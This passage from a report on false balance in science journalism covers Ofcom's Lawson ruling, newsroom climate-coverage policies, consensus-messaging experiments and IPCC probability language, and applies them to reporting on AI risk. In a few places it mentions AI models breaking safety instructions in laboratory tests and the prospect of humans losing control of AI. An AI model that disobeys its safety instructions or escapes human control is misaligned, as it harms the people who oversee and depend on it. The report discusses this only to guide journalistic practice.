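Ofcom (2018), the British broadcasting regulator, issued the most detailed ruling. It considered an interview that *Today* had broadcast in August 2017 with Nigel Lawson, a former chancellor of the exchequer who chaired the Global Warming Policy Foundation. Al Gore had a new climate film out, and the producers invited Lawson to answer Gore's argument that renewable energy had become cheap.

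Lawson went further and said that all the experts, including the IPCC, accepted that extreme weather had not increased. He also said that the average world temperature had slightly declined over the previous ten years. Both statements were false. The presenter answered the first by repeating what Gore had told him. After the second, he said there was "an argument on both sides" and returned to solar power.

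One listener also complained about Lawson's economic claims that England had some of the highest energy costs in the world and that Britain taxed fossil fuels and did not subsidise them. Ofcom found both claims duly accurate. The ranking of British energy prices depended on which prices you compared, and the BBC's environment analyst had concluded that Lawson was right about subsidies in Britain and Gore was right about subsidies worldwide. Ofcom therefore found the BBC in breach of its accuracy rule for Lawson's claims about science but not for his claims about economics.

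Ofcom left the choice of guests to the BBC but objected that the programme hadn't told listeners that Lawson's view of the science ran against the weight of scientific opinion, and that the presenter wasn't ready to challenge him. The BBC had already upheld a complaint about a 2014 edition of *Today*, in which Lawson debated the climate scientist Brian Hoskins as though their views on the science had equal standing. In 2017 the producers avoided that mistake by interviewing Lawson without a scientist, but this meant nobody in the conversation corrected him.

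The same standard applies to exaggeration. Science Feedback (2017), a fact-checking organisation, pointed out that two months before the Lawson interview, BBC News had broadcast Stephen Hawking's misleading comparison of future warming on Earth with the runaway greenhouse conditions on Venus.

### "The referee has spoken"

Five months after Ofcom's ruling, the BBC's director of news sent staff a four-page briefing and offered them an hour's training. *BBC issues internal guidance on how to report climate change* (Hickman, 2018) published the briefing's editorial policy, in which the BBC admitted that it got coverage of climate change "wrong too often". The BBC accepted the IPCC's position as the best science and told journalists that they didn't need a "denier" for balance, just as they wouldn't invite somebody to deny that Manchester United had won 2–0 last Saturday.

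Even so, the BBC said that it did not exclude any shade of opinion and that a programme might occasionally hear from a denier if a knowledgeable interviewer challenged them. Contrarians could debate how fast and how severely the climate would change, and what governments should do. Journalists had to make clear guests' affiliations and potentially their funding. The BBC also warned against overstatement. A reporter could say that climate change makes a type of flood more frequent and severe, but saying that it caused a particular flood might go beyond the evidence.

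NBC's *Meet the Press* was stricter, but only for a single hour-long programme devoted to climate change on 30 December 2018, according to NBCUniversal News Group's *Special Edition of “Meet the Press with Chuck Todd”* (2018). Its host, Chuck Todd, announced that he would give no time to climate deniers because "the science is settled, even if political opinion is not". Hymas notes in *NBC's Meet the Press neglected climate change for years* that the guests included politicians from both parties who had advocated climate action. By Todd's reasoning, a politician who accepted the science but opposed expensive emissions cuts would also have belonged on the programme.

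### Doubter or denier

Two other well-known policies cover vocabulary rather than who may speak. In September 2015 the Associated Press (AP), whose stylebook many American newsrooms follow, told its journalists to write "climate change doubters" or "those who reject mainstream climate science" and to avoid "skeptics" and "deniers". Colford's *An addition to AP Stylebook entry on global warming* says scientists who debunk pseudoscience had complained that people who rejected climate science were usurping the word "skeptic". It also says "denier" had "the pejorative ring of Holocaust denier". AP's science writer Seth Borenstein, quoted by the Center for News Literacy, called "climate denial" a phrase advocates had invented. Critics in Media Matters' *Experts Criticize Associated Press For Disavowing Term "Climate Change Denier"* (2015) thought "doubters" gave people who reject climate science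 undeserved legitimacy.

In 2019, the *Guardian* replaced "climate sceptic" with "climate science denier". Zeldin-O'Neill explains in *'It's a crisis, not a change'* that the newspaper's journalists would also write "climate emergency" or "climate crisis" for the broader effects, because "climate change" no longer reflected how serious the situation was. They could still use "climate change" in specific scientific contexts.

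AP and the *Guardian* accepted the same science but disagreed about whether to use "denier", so the science could not have settled the choice. "Emergency" also involves a judgment about how severe and urgent the problem is, which most of the other policies leave open. Reporters covering AI risk could avoid both "denier" and "doomer" by saying what a person believes.

AP later advised against giving a platform to "unqualified claims or sources" for the sake of including all views, according to Michigan Capitol Confidential. For example, a reporter covering a study of climate change's effects need not look for someone to say that humans have no influence on the climate.

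### The common rule

Apart from the changes in vocabulary, these policies set much the same rule. Once the relevant experts have settled a factual claim, journalists don't need to find someone to deny it, and they should correct or challenge anyone who does. They can still air debates about how bad the consequences will be, how soon they will come, what a response would cost and who should pay, as long as the participants get their facts right.

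The rule needs a referee. Thornton and the BBC both named the IPCC, which spared them from having to judge the physics themselves.

### Whether practice changed

Newspapers had mostly changed before anyone wrote these rules, so the rules largely confirmed what their reporters were already doing. Maxwell Boykoff found that by 2006, five years before Jones's review, American newspapers no longer diverged significantly from the science.

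The BBC continued to stage climate debates after its policy changed. In March 2014, Jones accused BBC News of "sticking two fingers up" at its management by repeating the mistakes he had described (Ponsford, 2014, *‘BBC News sticking two fingers up to management’*). A month later, a parliamentary committee criticised the broadcaster for giving opinions and scientific fact the same weight (CBS News, *BBC tries to improve climate for climate coverage*). In the summer of 2018, after the Lawson ruling, BBC Radio Cambridgeshire staged a debate over whether humans had caused climate change, featuring a campaigner with an undergraduate science degree and a scientist from another field (DeSmog, 2018, *Scientists Urged to Take a Stand Against BBC’s False Balance*).

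The staff briefing didn't end the complaints either. In October 2018, *Newsnight* interviewed Myron Ebell about the IPCC's new report. Ebell, a former adviser to Donald Trump, was known for calling global warming a hoax, and SEJ's *BBC Condemned For Inviting Climate Denier Ebell To Debate IPCC Report* records the criticism that followed. The invitation didn't break BBC policy, because the BBC had told staff that they could occasionally hear from a denier, so the issue was how well the presenter challenged him.

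These are a handful of broadcasts from an enormous output, and critics chose most of them. They show that a written policy didn't stop the practice, but not how common it was.

### Dissent and trust

Conservative critics argue that such rules silence people. O'Neil (2024), in *'Avoid False Balance'*, wrote that AP's style rules often "exclude conservative views from the outset". In CalWatchdog's *L.A. Times bans letters doubting climate change* (2013), a veteran of newspaper opinion pages argued that those pages exist to encourage responsible debate, even on the most controversial issues. Thornton had already said that he was refusing a false statement, not a political opinion. The CalWatchdog writer also accepted some limits on what contributors could assert, since his own website removed libellous comments.

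The critics have a better case when an editor treats a policy position as a finding, or puts a loaded label on anyone who questions a forecast. Ofcom protected Lawson's remarks about energy prices, which many climate campaigners did not welcome.

John Bridcut, who wrote an earlier BBC report on impartiality, told Jones that the BBC should not close down an argument while intelligent and articulate opponents remained, though it needn't give them equal time. That test would let a well-funded campaign keep almost any question open by hiring good speakers. But Bridcut was right that it is hard to know when a debate is over, and contrarians have sometimes won. Two Australian scientists once seemed eccentric for claiming that bacteria cause stomach ulcers, but later received a Nobel Prize. Jones thought the media should have given a hearing to the Australians, who had evidence, but not to someone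 who blamed demonic possession.

Neither Thornton nor the BBC explained what evidence would justify reopening a settled question. That hardly matters for the cause of warming, but findings about AI models go out of date quickly, so an editor who treats one as settled should also decide when to review it.

Others warn that excluding deniers reduces trust in the media. Independent Women's *Debate Dies in Chuck Todd's Darkness* (2019) paired Todd's decision to leave them out with a poll in which nearly 70% of Americans distrusted the people who deliver the news. The poll was about news in general, so it can't show that leaving out deniers caused the distrust. Fox News reported that Todd defended his decision and blamed a "conservative echo chamber" for the lack of trust, but his explanation is no better supported. Ofcom held that audiences trust broadcasters to get the facts right, and on that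 view leaving Lawson's errors uncorrected also threatened trust.

### What newsrooms advise about AI

Most newsroom policies on AI are about how journalists may use it. Journalism organisations had issued no consistent standards on how to cover it by May 2026, according to The Objective's *Should journalism have an industry-wide ethics policy for covering artificial intelligence?* (2026). The Society of Professional Journalists was then revising its code of ethics for the first time since 2014.

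AP has gone further than most. In August 2023 it told reporters to beware of far-fetched claims from AI developers and to avoid quoting company representatives on the power of their technology without checking what they say. Meir's *AI guidance, terms added to AP Stylebook* adds that journalists should not focus "entirely on far-off futures" at the expense of present concerns. The advice about checking resembles Ofcom's demand that presenters challenge Lawson, and it applies equally well to executives' boasts and warnings. The advice about far-off futures is less useful now that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic is warning of extinction within ten years. He may be wrong, but a reporter can't dismiss that as a distant prospect.

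AP expanded its stylebook's AI chapter in May 2026. *AP Stylebook expands artificial intelligence entry* (Roush, 2026) lists new entries on AI agents, "AI slop" and "vibe coding", but none on catastrophic risk.

In a training kit from the Journalism AI Library, the trainer Olaya Argüeso Pérez tells journalists to avoid describing AI as an existential threat and to focus on present harms. This advice is sensible if it means reporters shouldn't state the threat as fact, but if it means they shouldn't cover the question, it is stricter than newsrooms' climate policies, which left unsettled questions open.

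Reporters disagree about how far to believe AI companies. Jasmine Sun, who covers AI for the *Atlantic*, told The Objective that Anthropic's chief executive believes his own predictions of huge job losses, though "that doesn't mean he's right". Ed Zitron, a writer who also works in public relations, thinks the companies have every incentive to mislead reporters. The Lawson ruling suggests a way to avoid this argument, because Ofcom asked whether Lawson's statements were correct and whether anyone had challenged them, not whether he was sincere.

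Journalists can't use that approach to check a forecast in advance, but they can revisit the forecast later. A panellist in the Reuters Institute's *AI and the Future of News 2026* (2026) recommended following up on claims about what AI will do to see whether they came true. Reporters rarely do this, and it would work for warnings as well as promises.

### Three claims on the letters page

Thornton's test is a simple way to try the climate rule on AI. The letters in the table are invented.

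| Claim | Letter an editor could refuse as false | Letter an editor could print |
|---|---|---|
| AI models have broken safety instructions in laboratory tests (well supported) | "No AI model has ever disobeyed its safety instructions." | "The tests are so artificial that they tell us little about ordinary use." |
| People are likely to lose control of advanced AI (disputed) | "Experts agree that we will lose control," or "Experts agree that we won't." | "We will lose control within 20 years," or "We will keep control, because companies can't sell what they can't steer." |
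| AI will kill everyone by 2030 (speculative) | "Scientists have proved that AI will kill us all by 2030." | "I expect AI to kill us all by 2030, and here is why." |

Only the first claim allows a reporter to leave out people who deny it. The UN's AI panel has reported such behaviour, and a story about a new test doesn't need a guest to say the behaviour never happens. The reporter should still ask how realistic the test was and who ran it, because a lack of such questions weakened the BBC's science coverage.

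A debate between two well-informed people is a fair format for covering loss of control, since experts are divided on it. The presenter should describe that division at the start, so that listeners don't have to infer it from the number of guests. Each guest can argue for a forecast, but the presenter should step in if either says the experts are all on one side.

Editors who remember only that the climate rule kept deniers off the air are most likely to misapply it to a prediction that AI will cause extinction by 2030. That claim isn't settled, so the rule gives no reason to exclude people who reject it. Following Ofcom's advice about Lawson, a reporter who interviews someone making the prediction should tell the audience that most researchers surveyed think extinction unlikely, and be ready to ask what the date is based on. Reporters should treat a guest who puts the risk at zero the same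 way, because the UN panel knows of no reliable estimate.

Reporters need to treat politicians' opinions separately from those of experts. When President Trump called the extinction fears a "hoax", this was news because a president's opinion affects policy, much as Boaden found belief in witchcraft relevant to the spread of HIV. A reporter can quote him for that reason without counting him as an expert who disagrees with Hubinger.

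## What false balance and consensus messages do to audiences

Newsroom rules against false balance are based on the assumption that people who hear one expert on each side will think experts are evenly divided. Psychologists have tested this assumption and a possible remedy, the consensus message, which is a statement of what share of experts agree, such as "97% of climate scientists". Most of these experiments concern climate change, vaccines or economics, and hardly any concern AI.

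### Two comments and an exact count

In *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, the psychologist Derek Koehler (2016) found that two conflicting comments skewed people's judgment of expert opinion even when they were given the exact percentages of experts on each side. He recruited 402 Americans online and showed each of them one of four statements about economics, with the percentages of a panel of leading economists who agreed, disagreed or were uncertain. The economists largely agreed on two of the statements. For example, 93% thought a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than policies such as fuel-economy rules, and 2% disagreed. They were split on the other two, including whether a higher federal minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs, which 38% thought it would and 36% thought it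 would not.

Some participants saw only the percentages, while the others also read a brief comment from one economist on each side. On the statements that most economists accepted, people who read the comments perceived less agreement and were less likely to say there was enough of it to guide government policy. On the statements that divided the economists, the comments made little difference.

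The comments may have changed people's impression of the panel more than their understanding of the numbers. Koehler also asked participants how many of 20 additional economists would agree with the statement, and the comments' effect on their answers was too small to rule out chance. A reader might therefore remember that 93% of economists support a claim and still think it is controversial.

Koehler found something similar in three film-review studies with about 800 people in total. Everyone saw how many critics had liked or disliked each film, and some also read extracts from its best and worst reviews. These readers were slightly worse at telling acclaimed films from mediocre ones. The effect was largest in the study where they had to rate each extract and so couldn't skim it. Koehler suspects that balance could distort judgments more in ordinary news, where a quarrel may attract more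 attention than a percentage in the background.

*Why People Are Confused About What Experts Really Think* (2016), a University of Waterloo article for general readers, suggests several explanations for this confusion. Readers may picture one person on each side and treat the pair as representative of the whole profession. They may struggle to discount a plausible argument even when they know that few experts share it, or the conflict itself may make them feel unsure.

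If the same pattern holds for AI, the harm from pairing two opposing experts depends on the claim. A story that quoted one expert on each side of whether AI models have ever broken safety instructions in laboratory tests would mislead readers, even if it also gave accurate figures. The same format would probably do much less harm in a story about whether people will lose control of AI, because experts are divided on that.

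### Whether a correction helps

Megan Imundo and David Rapp (2021) tested false balance on climate change itself in three experiments. They showed people contrarian claims, such as "climate change is not a problem" (Northwestern University, *The Dangers of 'Balanced' Climate Change Reporting*, 2021). The claims lowered people's estimates of expert agreement whether they appeared alone or alongside the mainstream view, and whether or not the contrarian had relevant expertise. Reporters therefore can't count on readers to discount a doubter who has weak credentials.

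People who read a weight-of-evidence statement after the contrarian claims showed no such drop, and some of their beliefs and estimates moved closer to the science. Rapp told Northwestern University that when you remind people of the consensus, "they take that up and they use it".

This result can be reconciled with Koehler's, whose participants misjudged expert agreement even when they had exact figures, because the two studies made different comparisons. Imundo and Rapp tested whether a statement about the evidence could undo the harm from contrarian claims. Koehler compared readers who saw only the figures with readers who also saw conflicting comments, to test whether the comments still did harm. A weight-of-evidence statement improves a balanced story, but readers would understand expert opinion better still if the story didn't pair opposing experts.

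Broadcasters could instead change the mix of guests. Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020), in *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, tested this in three experiments with 887 people, mostly students at German universities. Participants read about an invented disease and a recommended vaccine, then watched a mock television discussion in which the vaccine's opponents questioned its safety and the honesty of health authorities. Some panels had three advocates of the science and three deniers, while others had five advocates and one denier.

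In every experiment, the discussion made viewers less willing to get vaccinated. Outnumbering the denier five to one didn't reliably reduce the harm, even when all six guests spoke. Viewers generally noticed the imbalance, since at least 80% of those asked could recall how many advocates took part.

Having an advocate rebut the denier's claims worked much better at limiting the damage to viewers' attitudes. Schmid and colleagues also had some participants read a short explanation of false balance before the discussion. This warning helped a little, whether or not anyone rebutted the denier, though in the last experiment it had no clear effect on general attitudes to the vaccine. These results support Ofcom's emphasis in the Lawson case on having a presenter ready to challenge the guest.

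The warning would be harder to use for AI. Viewers were told that a debate can give a poorly supported view too much weight, but they had to work out for themselves whether that had happened. Before a debate on losing control of AI, each viewer could apply the warning to whichever guest they already disagreed with.

A rebuttal that repeats a false claim may also make the claim more believable. Nieman Lab's *Repetition makes climate misinformation feel more true* (2024) describes experiments with 172 people, most of whom accepted climate science. Seeing a claim a second time made it seem truer, whether it was a sceptic's claim or a scientist's. The effect doesn't depend on whether the claim is true, so the frequent repetition in September 2026 of the line that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade may have made it more believable, although nobody has tested that.

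### How a consensus message is supposed to work

Many psychologists who worry about false balance recommend telling people directly how much scientists agree. According to their main theory, the gateway belief model, a consensus message raises perceived consensus, which is a person's estimate of how much experts agree. The higher estimate makes people more likely to believe that climate change is happening and that humans cause it, and more worried about it. Those changes then increase support for action.

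The theory is plausible because few people can check climate physics for themselves. According to *The gateway (mis)belief model*, people can process a consensus message by thinking it through carefully or by using the rule of thumb that agreement implies correctness. Frank Luntz relied on the same idea when he advised Republicans to stress scientific uncertainty.

Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2015), in *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief*, tested the gateway belief model on 1,104 Americans. Ten groups saw the message that 97% of climate scientists have concluded that human-caused climate change is happening, in formats such as plain text, a pie chart or a metaphor. An eleventh group, the control, did not see the message. Everyone answered the same questions at the start and end of the survey. The message raised people's estimates of scientific agreement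 by 12.8 percentage points compared with the control group.

The researchers then estimated how strongly each change went with the next, on scales from 0 to 100. Each extra point of perceived consensus, for example, went with 0.12 of a point more belief that climate change is happening. Their figures allow anyone to follow the 12.8 points through the model:

1. Belief that climate change is happening rises by 12.8 × 0.12, or about 1.5 points.
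2. Belief that humans cause it rises by 12.8 × 0.15, or about 1.9 points.
3. Worry rises by 12.8 × 0.07, or about 0.9 points, plus about 0.4 points by way of the two beliefs, which makes 1.3.
4. Support for action rises by 1.5 × 0.08, plus 1.9 × 0.08, plus 1.3 × 0.19, or about 0.5 points in all.

By the model's figures, a message that moves people's estimate of expert agreement by almost 13 points moves their support for action by half a point out of 100. The effect shrinks because each link in the model passes on only a fraction of the change before it.

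### Kahan's reanalysis

Dan Kahan, a Yale law professor who studies how people judge risk, argued that the experiment hadn't shown even that much. In *The “Gateway Belief” illusion* (2017), he reanalysed the data and compared people who saw the message with a control group who read distractor material. Support for action rose by about two points more in the message group, but a gap at least that large would appear by chance about one time in nine. Belief that climate change was happening rose by 2.5 points more, which was also within the range of chance.

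His main objection is to the links after the first one. In an experiment, researchers can attribute a difference between groups to the message because chance alone decided who saw it. But van der Linden's team calculated the later links across everybody, including the control group. Those links show that people whose estimate of scientific agreement rose also tended to become more worried, for whatever reason. For example, someone in a more agreeable mood at the end of a survey might give higher answers to every question. The model therefore implies the half-point effect in the worked example, but nobody measured it.

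Kahan also reported that nearly a third of the people who saw the message gave exactly 97% as their new estimate. Some may have changed their minds about climate scientists, but others may only have repeated the number they had just read. Researchers who ask for the estimate minutes after supplying the answer will have trouble telling the two groups apart.

He found significant but very small effects on worry and on belief in a human cause. The question about the cause had another weakness, because respondents were told to assume that climate change was happening. Someone who thought it was a hoax could therefore give a higher answer without accepting that humans were changing the climate.

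### Six times as many people

Kahan also objected to repeating the study with about six times as many people, because a large enough sample can make a trivial effect statistically significant. Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach (2019) reported a replication on that scale, with 6,301 Americans, in *The Gateway Belief Model*. This time they divided people almost equally between the message and a neutral word-sorting task, and reported results for each group.

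The researchers disguised the purpose of the survey with questions about drunk driving and the Apple Watch, and presented the message as a random pick from a database of media statements. The table's last column gives the effect size, which is the difference between the groups divided by the typical spread in people's answers.

| Measure | Change with message | Change without it | Difference | Effect size |
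|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated share of climate scientists who agree (0–100%) | +16.81 | +0.62 | 16.19 | 0.88 |
| Belief that global warming is happening (1–7) | +0.21 | +0.08 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Belief that humans cause it (1–7) | +0.27 | +0.07 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Worry (1–7) | +0.28 | +0.18 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Support for action (1–7) | +0.11 | +0.03 | 0.08 | 0.09 |

The average gain in support is equivalent to eight in every hundred people moving up one step on a seven-step scale while the rest stay where they were. Worry rose by 0.18 even among people who had only sorted words and never saw the message, almost two-thirds of the rise among those who read it, which shows why a control group matters.

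The replication is a good answer to one of Kahan's criticisms. He had calculated that the 2015 data on support for action were nine times more consistent with no effect than with an effect. By a similar measure, the 2019 data were 13 times more consistent with an effect than with no effect. The message seems to have increased support slightly, at least when participants were asked a few minutes after reading it.

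It is harder to say whether such a small effect matters. Van der Linden and colleagues argue that a single sentence can't do much and that small shifts add up across a population. They calculate that an effect size of 0.15 would take public support from 50% to 54%, and point out that the Brexit referendum was closer than that. But the effect on support for action was 0.09, and the study measured that support by asking only whether people should be doing more or less to reduce climate change, not whether they supported a particular tax or law.

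They also accept that the experiment can't fully establish the order of events in their model. To show that worry increases support, researchers would have to change people's worry separately and see whether their support changed too.

### Whether people reject experts they dislike

Kahan's more general theory is that people judge evidence partly by whether it suits their group. In a 2011 experiment, he and two colleagues described fictional scientists with impressive credentials and varied their positions on subjects such as climate change. Participants were much more likely to call a scientist an expert when the scientist's position fitted their own cultural outlook. On this theory, a conservative who hears that 97% of climate scientists agree may decide not to trust climate scientists, and the message could push the two parties further apart.

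The 2019 replication found no sign of this. Conservatives raised their estimates of scientific agreement more than liberals did, partly because they started lower, at 62% compared with 76% for liberals. Van der Linden and colleagues suggest that changing your mind about what scientists think is less threatening than changing your mind about climate change itself. But conservatives didn't reliably change their own beliefs more than liberals did. Kahan had found the same in the 2015 data, where Republicans changed more than Democrats only in their estimate of what scientists think.

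Both sides in this dispute cite some of the same studies. Van der Linden and colleagues say Toby Bolsen and James Druckman confirmed the main steps of their model, while Kahan says the pair found no effect on policy support and a backlash among politically sophisticated Republicans. Kahan's paper cites an experiment by Graham Dixon and colleagues because consensus messages failed to influence beliefs, while van der Linden and colleagues cite it because conservatives didn't react against the messages. A reporter who relied on either paper's summary of the research would get a one-sided picture.

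Later and larger studies have mostly supported the claim that consensus messages don't polarise people. In 2022 Aart van Stekelenburg and colleagues combined 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccines. On average, consensus messages had an effect size of 0.55 on perceived consensus and 0.12 on belief in the scientific facts. The results for climate change and modified food were very similar, and there were too few vaccine experiments to judge separately.

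In 2024 Bojana Večkalov and colleagues published a test of consensus messages with 10,527 people in 27 countries. The standard message had an effect size of 0.47 on perceived consensus, between 0.06 and 0.10 on beliefs about climate change, and about 0.05 on worry. It had no direct effect on support for public action. The message worked better on people with right-leaning views and on those who trusted climate scientists less, who would resist it according to Kahan's theory. The participants were online volunteers, not representative samples of each country, so the averages are rough.

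Večkalov's team also tested a longer message, which added that 88% of climate scientists consider climate change a crisis. It worked no better than the usual one. Journalists may therefore gain nothing by adding a judgment about severity to a finding about causes, even when most scientists share that judgment.

### Outside the experiment

A news article is a harder test of a consensus message than a sentence shown alone. Rode, Iqbal and colleagues (2021) put a consensus message inside a news article about climate change and compared it with the same article without the message, a plain consensus statement and a control condition. Among their 1,048 participants, the article with the message raised perceived scientific agreement about as much as the plain statement did. Neither changed people's other attitudes to climate change.

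This result is fairly encouraging for a reporter, because the sentence gave readers accurate information about what scientists think, as a news story should. It would disappoint a campaigner who hoped it would also win support for a carbon tax.

Real audiences also hear claims that dispute the consensus. *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change* cites experiments in which people lowered their estimates of scientific agreement after reading material from sceptical organisations, reading news that gave sceptics disproportionate space, or watching a video alleging a climate conspiracy. In their 2015 paper, van der Linden and colleagues conceded that a controlled experiment may overstate how well a message would work amid conflicting claims. They thought repeated messages from a variety of trusted people would have more effect than a single exposure.

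Kahan doubts this, because campaigners had publicised the consensus for over a decade with little visible result. Van der Linden and colleagues reply that organised misinformation cancelled out much of the effect, and that Americans' awareness of the consensus had been rising since 2010. Both replies are plausible, but neither shows that the messages caused the rise, since the weather, politics and news coverage also changed in those years.

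There is little evidence on how long the effects last. Kahan cites an experiment by Tatyana Deryugina and Olga Shurchkov in which a consensus message immediately made Americans think it more likely that humans were causing climate change. Six months later, their beliefs no longer differed significantly from what they had been before the message. The message didn't increase their support for climate policies, even at first. One experiment can't settle the question, but most others measure people's views within minutes, so they can't show whether the effects last.

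These findings also give some support to Roger Pielke Jr.'s argument that newspapers could hardly have held back American climate policy by keeping the public in doubt. If correcting people's idea of the consensus barely affects their support for action, distorting it probably didn't reduce that support much either. But the experiments measure the effect of a single exposure, while newspapers and television balanced the two sides for more than a decade.

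### An evening at Harvard

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that tells people what AI experts think and compares them with a control group. The closest study is *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued for 13 minutes that advanced AI threatens human extinction. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised some counterarguments, and the audience asked questions.

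Soares and Kestin wrote the study, so the man who made the case also helped measure its effect. Of roughly 180 people in the room, 89 completed the survey both before and after. They estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, assuming companies could develop it largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50% to 70%.

Comparing the two medians makes the change look bigger than it was, because people chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the medians are the midpoints of neighbouring ranges. The average rose by only about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people, 54 of the 89, didn't change their answer, while 29 raised it and six lowered it.

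People who knew little about the subject changed their estimates most. Nine of the 15 who had heard only a little about it beforehand raised their estimates, and none lowered them. Among the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. Soares and Kestin suggest that experts may have been better able to assess the counterarguments, but say two people are too few to establish a trend.

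The study has no control group, so it can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of answering the same question twice in one evening, or of being in a room with a speaker who clearly hopes for a high number. The researchers acknowledge the risk of social pressure and that the audience was self-selected.

Even with a control group, the evening wouldn't have tested a consensus message. Soares gave the audience arguments, and a person can find an argument convincing without learning how many researchers accept it. A modest lesson for journalists is that newcomers may be the easiest to persuade. Newcomers presumably made up a large share of the audience for AI news in September 2026.

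### What a proper test would need

The first difficulty in testing consensus messages about AI risk is finding a true one. *Influences of study design on the effectiveness of consensus messaging*, a study of messages about cannabis as a treatment for chronic pain, reports that the vast majority of experiments on the gateway belief model concern climate change. Most tests have used the 97% figure, and no survey of AI researchers supports a comparable message about catastrophic risk.

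Researchers could instead test whether journalists can convey disagreement accurately. They could use one well-supported claim, such as that AI models have broken safety instructions in laboratory tests, and one that divides experts, such as that people are likely to lose control of advanced AI. For each claim, they would randomly assign people to one of five groups.

| Group | What participants read |
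|---|---|
| Control | A story on an unrelated subject |
| One expert | A story quoting a researcher who accepts the claim |
| Two experts | The same story, with a researcher who rejects the claim |
| Two experts and figures | The same story again, with a summary of what the field thinks or has found |
| Figures only | The summary, with no individual experts |

Comparing the third and fourth groups would show whether a weight-of-evidence statement counters the effect of false balance, as it did for Imundo and Rapp. Comparing the fourth and fifth would repeat Koehler's test of whether quoting two opposing voices distorts people's judgment even when those people have the figures. The summary for the well-supported claim could draw on the UN AI panel's findings, but the summary for the disputed claim would first require a better survey of experts.

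The main measure should be how closely people's estimates of expert opinion match the best available evidence. The Harvard study reported how many people became more worried, which is useful for campaigners to know. A newsroom should count a story about a disputed claim as a failure if readers come away thinking that experts agree, whether for or against the claim.

Studies should test the effect of wording separately. The median answer in the AI Impacts survey was 5%, so a reporter could truthfully write that at least half of the researchers put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 5% or more, or that at least half put it at 5% or less. If the two sentences gave readers very different ideas of expert opinion, newsrooms would do better to report the spread of answers than to use either sentence alone.

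The size of the study depends on the effect researchers want to detect. About 65 people in each group would usually be enough to detect an effect on perceived consensus of the size found in past experiments. To detect an effect on policy support as small as the one in the 2019 replication, researchers would need about 1,900 people in each group, or nearly 10,000 for each claim. A university could therefore find out fairly cheaply whether a given way of reporting misleads people about what experts think, which is what journalists most need to know.

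The researchers should recruit people who haven't chosen to hear about AI risk and balance the groups by political party. They should ask about specific laws as well as whether people want action in general, publish their analysis plan in advance, and question the same people again several weeks and six months later.

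## How to report likelihoods

The share of experts who accept a claim is different from the probability of an event. Every glaciologist could agree, for example, that an ice sheet has a 10% chance of collapsing, and readers would need to know that probability as well as the agreement. The IPCC has tried to state such probabilities clearly since 2001.

### Two scales

IPCC authors use calibrated language, meaning words tied to stated probability ranges. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, give these ranges:

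| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so a very likely event is also likely. Authors can use extra terms such as "extremely likely" for 95% or more. They should not write "about as likely as not" to mean that they don't know. Calling the terms "calibrated" means only that they have defined meanings, and doesn't imply that nine in ten of the IPCC's "very likely" forecasts have come true.

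A separate scale, from very low to very high, gives the authors' confidence that a finding is valid, based on their view of the evidence (limited, medium or robust) and the degree of agreement (low, medium or high). Confidence is not a probability. You can be very confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, but you might guess the same 50% with low confidence for a coin you suspect is bent.

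Authors choose their terms according to how much they know:

1. If they poorly understand a process or can't measure it, they describe only the evidence and agreement, for example "limited evidence, low agreement".
2. If they know the direction of a change or its rough size, they add a level of confidence where they can.
3. If they can give a range, they attach a likelihood to it where possible, and otherwise a level of confidence.
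4. If they can estimate the probability of an event, they give a likelihood, but their confidence should be high or very high.
5. If they can work out the probabilities of all the possible outcomes, they publish those.

They also have to explain how they reached each judgment. When the evidence is overwhelming, they can drop the qualifiers and state a finding as fact.

The system can still confuse a careful reader. Future Earth's *Medium confusion* examines a sentence from the IPCC's 2014 report on the effects of warming. The sentence says that the warming needed to trigger tipping points is uncertain but that the risk of crossing them rises with temperature, and it ends with "(medium confidence)". The rating could apply to the whole sentence or only to its second half. A reporter who can't tell should ask one of the report's authors.

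### From "discernible" to "unequivocal"

The IPCC's statements about the human cause of warming gave reporters a way to follow scientists' growing certainty.

| Year | Claim | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | There is a "discernible human influence" on the climate | "The balance of evidence suggests" |
| 2001 | Greenhouse gases caused most of the past 50 years' warming | Likely (above 66%) |
| 2007 | Greenhouse gases from human activity caused most of the warming since the mid-20th century | Very likely (above 90%) |
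| 2013 | Human influence was the dominant cause of that warming | Extremely likely (at least 95%) |
| 2021 | Human influence has warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land | Unequivocal |

In 2001 a reporter could have written that people had probably caused most of the recent warming and still quoted a scientist who thought the human share was smaller, because "likely" left up to a one-in-three chance that greenhouse gases had not caused most of it. That chance didn't justify the balanced stories the Boykoffs counted, which gave equal attention to the view that natural fluctuations alone could explain the warming. By 2007 the remaining chance was at most one in ten, and by 2013 one in twenty, so a scientist who thought the human share was smaller deserved less and less space.

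The claim changed along with the certainty. The 1995 and 2021 statements concern whether people have affected the climate at all, while the three statements in between concern whether people caused most of the warming. A headline reporting that certainty had risen from 66% to 100% would therefore compare two different claims.

### How readers understand "very likely"

Many readers don't understand these words as the IPCC intends. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, asked 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois to read 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report and estimate the probabilities its authors had in mind. Some volunteers saw only the words, and others could also consult the IPCC's table of definitions. Two more groups saw a numerical range beside each term, either the IPCC's own or a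 narrower one. The table below gives the median estimates.

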